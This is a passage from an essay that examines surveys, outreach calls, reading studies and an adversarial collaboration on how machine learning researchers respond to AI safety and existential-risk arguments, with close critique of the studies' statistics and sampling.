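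Subfield may also matter. Among people in reinforcement learning, 30% never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 57% in computer vision. This would make sense, because researchers in reinforcement learning deal with badly chosen rewards all the time. But each group had only 19 people, and Gates warned that most of the subfield data shouldn't be trusted.

Belief in AGI was a better predictor of how people responded. Those who thought AGI would never happen were less likely to accept either argument, and none of them showed interest in working on alignment. But many people who expected AGI still rejected the arguments.

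### Arkose

Gates later founded Arkose, an organisation that held one-on-one calls with machine learning professionals to get them involved in AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it spoke to 311 of them. Arkose reports that the calls lasted 37 minutes on average and that 96% of people had only one. The caller introduced the catastrophic risks from AI, connected them to the person's expertise and suggested jobs, funding or training. This approach is close to what Hobbhahn found most helpful and what Gates's 13 interested researchers had asked for.

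Arkose found most of these people by emailing the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR authors it thought would benefit most. Overall, 2.3% of the people it invited responded. In an appeal for funding, Arkose said the rate had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after Victoria Brook took over from Gates as director. It thought this was partly because it had contacted the most promising people first, and partly because Brook was in Britain and many researchers were in the United States.

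Arkose's headline result is that 78% of professionals said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. According to a footnote, that is 78% of the 52% who gave feedback, or about 126 of 162 people. The other 149 gave no feedback, so the true share could be anywhere from 41%, if the call accelerated involvement for none of them, to 88%, if it did for all of them. It is probably below 78%, since people who found a call useless have less reason to fill in a feedback form, but the data don't show how far below.

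People also gave this feedback immediately after the call, when they could only predict what they would do. The acceleration was often modest. Of the first 115 people to give feedback, 42 chose one to three months, the most common answer. Someone already planning to move into AI safety could truthfully give that answer, although Arkose tried to reach people who knew little about the field.

Later outcomes would be more informative, but few are public. At the time of the funding appeal, Arkose had held 223 calls and received 12 replies to a form it sent after six months. Five of the people who replied had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. Hobbhahn rarely saw changes like these, but people who had made them were probably the most likely to reply. When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and publications,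 Arkose said privacy concerns made it hard to share specific successes.

Gates noticed during the earlier interviews that an interviewer's manner seemed to matter a lot, apart from the arguments. Arkose's feedback gives some reason to think that another person can run the calls equally well. 79% of those who gave feedback after a call with Gates reported an acceleration, compared with 76% after a call with Brook, though only 38 people rated Brook.

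Arkose estimated its running costs at about $1,000 per call. It applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and closed when none of them gave it enough to continue. Most gave little or no explanation. Arkose guessed that they might have worried about clumsy outreach putting senior researchers off AI safety.

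## Tests of what researchers read and what they already knew

Unlike a conversation, which depends partly on who is talking, a text is the same for every reader. In December 2022, Gates and Collin Burns, who had also commented on Hobbhahn's post, gave about 28 researchers eight introductions to AI safety and asked what they thought of them. They had chosen the researchers at random from authors at the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. The readings took about three and a half hours, so those who finished were probably more patient or more interested than the average author.

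Participants rated each text from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. In the combined ranking in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Jacob Steinhardt's series of blog posts on how larger AI models differ from smaller ones came first. Gates's own talk about the 2022 interviews came second. Sam Bowman's appeal to language researchers to engage with AI safety, a post on common arguments about alignment by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and a short essay by Stuart Russell took the next three places. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research came sixth. The last two were Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard with deep learning and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI.

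Several criticisms recurred in the written comments. Participants wanted empirical evidence, realism instead of speculation, and the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or on fears.

Gates and Burns thought highly of the texts by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, which are popular among effective altruists. They concluded that what effective altruists like may not work for machine learning researchers. They wanted more short technical primers, more published papers to send people (as Hobbhahn also advised) and more lists of problems that researchers could start on immediately.

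### Why the favourite text may not be the most persuasive

Gates and Burns didn't ask whether a text had changed anyone's mind. People can enjoy an essay, agree with it and learn from it without changing their views on the dangers of AI. A text that claims less is also easier to agree with, and Steinhardt barely argues for existential risk, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue for it directly.

Everyone also read the texts in the same order:

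| Order | Author | Time allowed | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Russell and Bowman | 30 minutes for both | 5 and 3 |
| 3 | Steinhardt | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 4 | Carlsmith | 30 minutes | 8 |
| 5 | Cotra | 30 minutes | 7 |
| 6 | Christiano | 30 minutes | 6 |
| 7 | Gates | 45 minutes | 2 |
| 8 | Schulman | 15 minutes | 4 |

Participants read the three least popular texts in a row, right after the most popular one. Tiredness alone can't explain the poor reception, because Gates's talk came later, took longer and did well. But Carlsmith may have seemed worse by contrast with Steinhardt. Steinhardt's posts also distinguish an "engineering" approach to AI safety from a "philosophy" approach, so participants had just learned a label for what they disliked about Carlsmith. If half of them had read Carlsmith first, Gates and Burns could have measured how much the order mattered.

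Participants could see who had written each text, so some of their criticisms may have been about status, since people are quicker to call an argument speculative when they don't respect its author. One reader of the study suggested repeating it with the names swapped, so that a well-known machine learning researcher appeared to have written Cotra's essay. But status can't explain the whole ranking, because Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, came second, and Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, came fifth.

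Some of the differences are also too small to rely on. In ratings of how much researchers liked them, Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. The standard error measures how much an average would vary from one sample of people to another. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is the square root of 0.2² + 0.2², or about 0.28, so the gap of 0.3 is only 1.06 standard errors. A reader who did this calculation got a p-value of 0.29, which means that if researchers in general liked the two equally, about 29% of samples would still show a gap at least this large.

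That calculation treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both texts. A better test would use the difference between each person's two ratings. This would be more sensitive if people who liked one text also tended to like the other, but the correlation between the ratings would have to be above about 0.7 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Gates hadn't expected a significant difference here. Steinhardt's lead over Carlsmith is more convincing, because Steinhardt came first on all three questions and Carlsmith came last or joint last on each.

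### Presentation or content

Gates and Burns took their results as a reason to write different introductions. Some readers objected that researchers might dislike Cotra's and Carlsmith's texts because they disagree with the claims in them. One wrote that it was risky to assume the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. This reader also found it suspicious how little intellectual credit effective altruists gave to machine learning researchers outside their movement.

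Gates replied that the interviews had already covered some of the reasons for disagreement, and that AI researchers have different goals from effective altruists. Someone with selfish goals could rationally work on AI even if the risk was high. This might explain why people keep doing their research, but not why they would find an argument for the risk unconvincing.

The written criticisms support both sides. Asking to hear from AI researchers is a complaint about the speaker, while asking for empirical evidence is an objection to the argument that rewriting Carlsmith's talk in the style of a conference paper wouldn't answer. Gates's talk is the best evidence that the topic alone didn't put people off, because it is mostly about alignment and existential risk. But it reports what other researchers think, so participants could have found it informative without accepting the arguments.

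There was also disagreement about whether a gentler introduction is a good idea. It could get people thinking about alignment and make them more open to the arguments about extinction a year later, but it could also lead them to work on topics with little bearing on extinction. One reader worried about choosing arguments by how well people receive them, because this works just as well for false arguments as for true ones.

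To separate the effects of presentation and content, a study would have to give randomly assigned groups the same argument in different styles, or under different names, and measure their beliefs before and after. No study described here has done this, although a later one did assign texts at random and measure beliefs twice.

### Field's experiment

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Those contacted were mainly NeurIPS authors, but also included PhD students, some of Field's LinkedIn connections and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely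 to respond.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field based these on 42 of Gates's interviews, using the language model Claude to pick out the main objections. Each participant then read one randomly assigned text and rated the statements again. The four texts were:

- Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which was also in Gates and Burns's pilot
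- an extract from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies
- an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, with a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the baseline

None of the texts had a statistically significant effect on beliefs, and Field describes the changes for each as minor. Overall, participants became slightly less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, and slightly more inclined to say that technical researchers should be concerned about them. But responses to Aschenbrenner's scenario were similar to responses to the WIRED article, so some of the small shift may have come from answering the same questions twice, or from guessing what Field was interested in.

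The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between people's answers before and after, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if one moved its readers about 0.6 points further than the other. Few people change their minds that much after reading for less than five minutes. Field also measured beliefs right after the reading, so the experiment couldn't detect an effect that took weeks to develop.

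Participants found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing of the four, but it didn't detectably change their beliefs. This is another reason not to treat Gates and Burns's ratings as a measure of persuasion. It also shows how much a text's rating depends on the others it is compared with, since Russell came only fifth in their pilot.

Some of the complaints had also come up in the pilot. One participant saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from a graph and said that anyone who could predict the future from trends would be rich. This is a fair objection to assuming that a trend must continue, but AI has improved a great deal since the survey, so ignoring the trend would have been a mistake.

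### Tools and agents

Field describes two worldviews among the experts. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

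Field found that these answers tend to go together, but that doesn't mean most people belong to one camp or the other. The average answers to the three "tool" statements were all close to neutral. Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. That is a reasonable position, since someone can think the danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously.

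Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", another name for the argument from instrumental incentives. In the results, 63% of the experts had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, including 21% who knew it well or fairly well. Field wrongly writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it.

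"Alignment" was better known, and 70% of the academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem. In Gates's interviews in early 2022, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The term probably became better known after ChatGPT came out, though some of the difference may be due to who chose to answer a survey about AI safety.

People who knew the terms were more worried by some measures. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

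The correlations are weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of -0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. It had almost no correlation (0.09) with thinking that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and people who find the basic argument weak have little reason to learn its vocabulary. This is especially true of the AI safety researchers, who know the terms and chose the field partly out of concern. They rated their agreement that the risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics. There seem to have been only seven or eight of them, but their answers differed enough that they could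 account for much of the correlation.

People can also know or accept an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the participants (51%) agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 63% were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", so at least 14% must have accepted much of the idea without knowing its name. Randomly assigning texts was a better test of whether learning causes concern. It showed no clear effect, but a five-minute extract can't teach anyone much of the literature.

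### What AGI stands for

Field's participants rated their own knowledge, whereas Leo Gao tested people at NeurIPS 2024 by asking them what AGI stands for. He had told his friends that half the people there wouldn't know what AGI is, and 24 of the 38 who responded answered correctly. He reports on nablatheta that most people he approached agreed to answer, and that one wrong guess was "Amazon general intelligence".

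With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 77%, so Gao's guess of half may have been right. He asked only about the acronym, so he may have missed people who know the idea by another name and counted some who recognize the acronym but haven't thought about the risks.

Gao also asked 21 people at ICLR 2025 for their P(doom). The median was 10% and the mean was 18.7%, so a few people must have given much higher answers than the rest. Some researchers don't know what AGI stands for, but if these answers are roughly typical, many others think there is a substantial risk.

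### Eight weeks of argument

People might change their minds if they had longer to consider the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, and the other two were experts in the field.

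They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and discussing the subject online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even the drop from 25% to 20% wasn't all due to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

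Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the sceptics' views. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly, and they doubted that arguments with many steps were a good way to predict the future. Carlsmith's argument, the least popular in Gates and Burns's pilot, has many steps.

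The sceptics were more open to evidence from real systems. One of the questions most likely to change minds was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

The sceptics gave low estimates for this century, but they still took the risks from AI seriously. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". The sceptics' median estimate for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

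Readers disagreed about how much it counts against the arguments that the sceptics weren't persuaded. One reader, a superforecaster who hadn't taken part, thought that if careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and still find it weak, the argument probably isn't good enough. Others pointed out that the organisers had chosen these people for their scepticism. The superforecaster replied that an earlier tournament had used a less selective group, and most of that group hadn't been persuaded either.

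The participants also weren't a sample of machine learning academics. Most of the sceptics were chosen for their forecasting ability, and the concerned experts came through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups started with firm views. A PhD student who has thought little about the subject might change their mind far more easily, in either direction.
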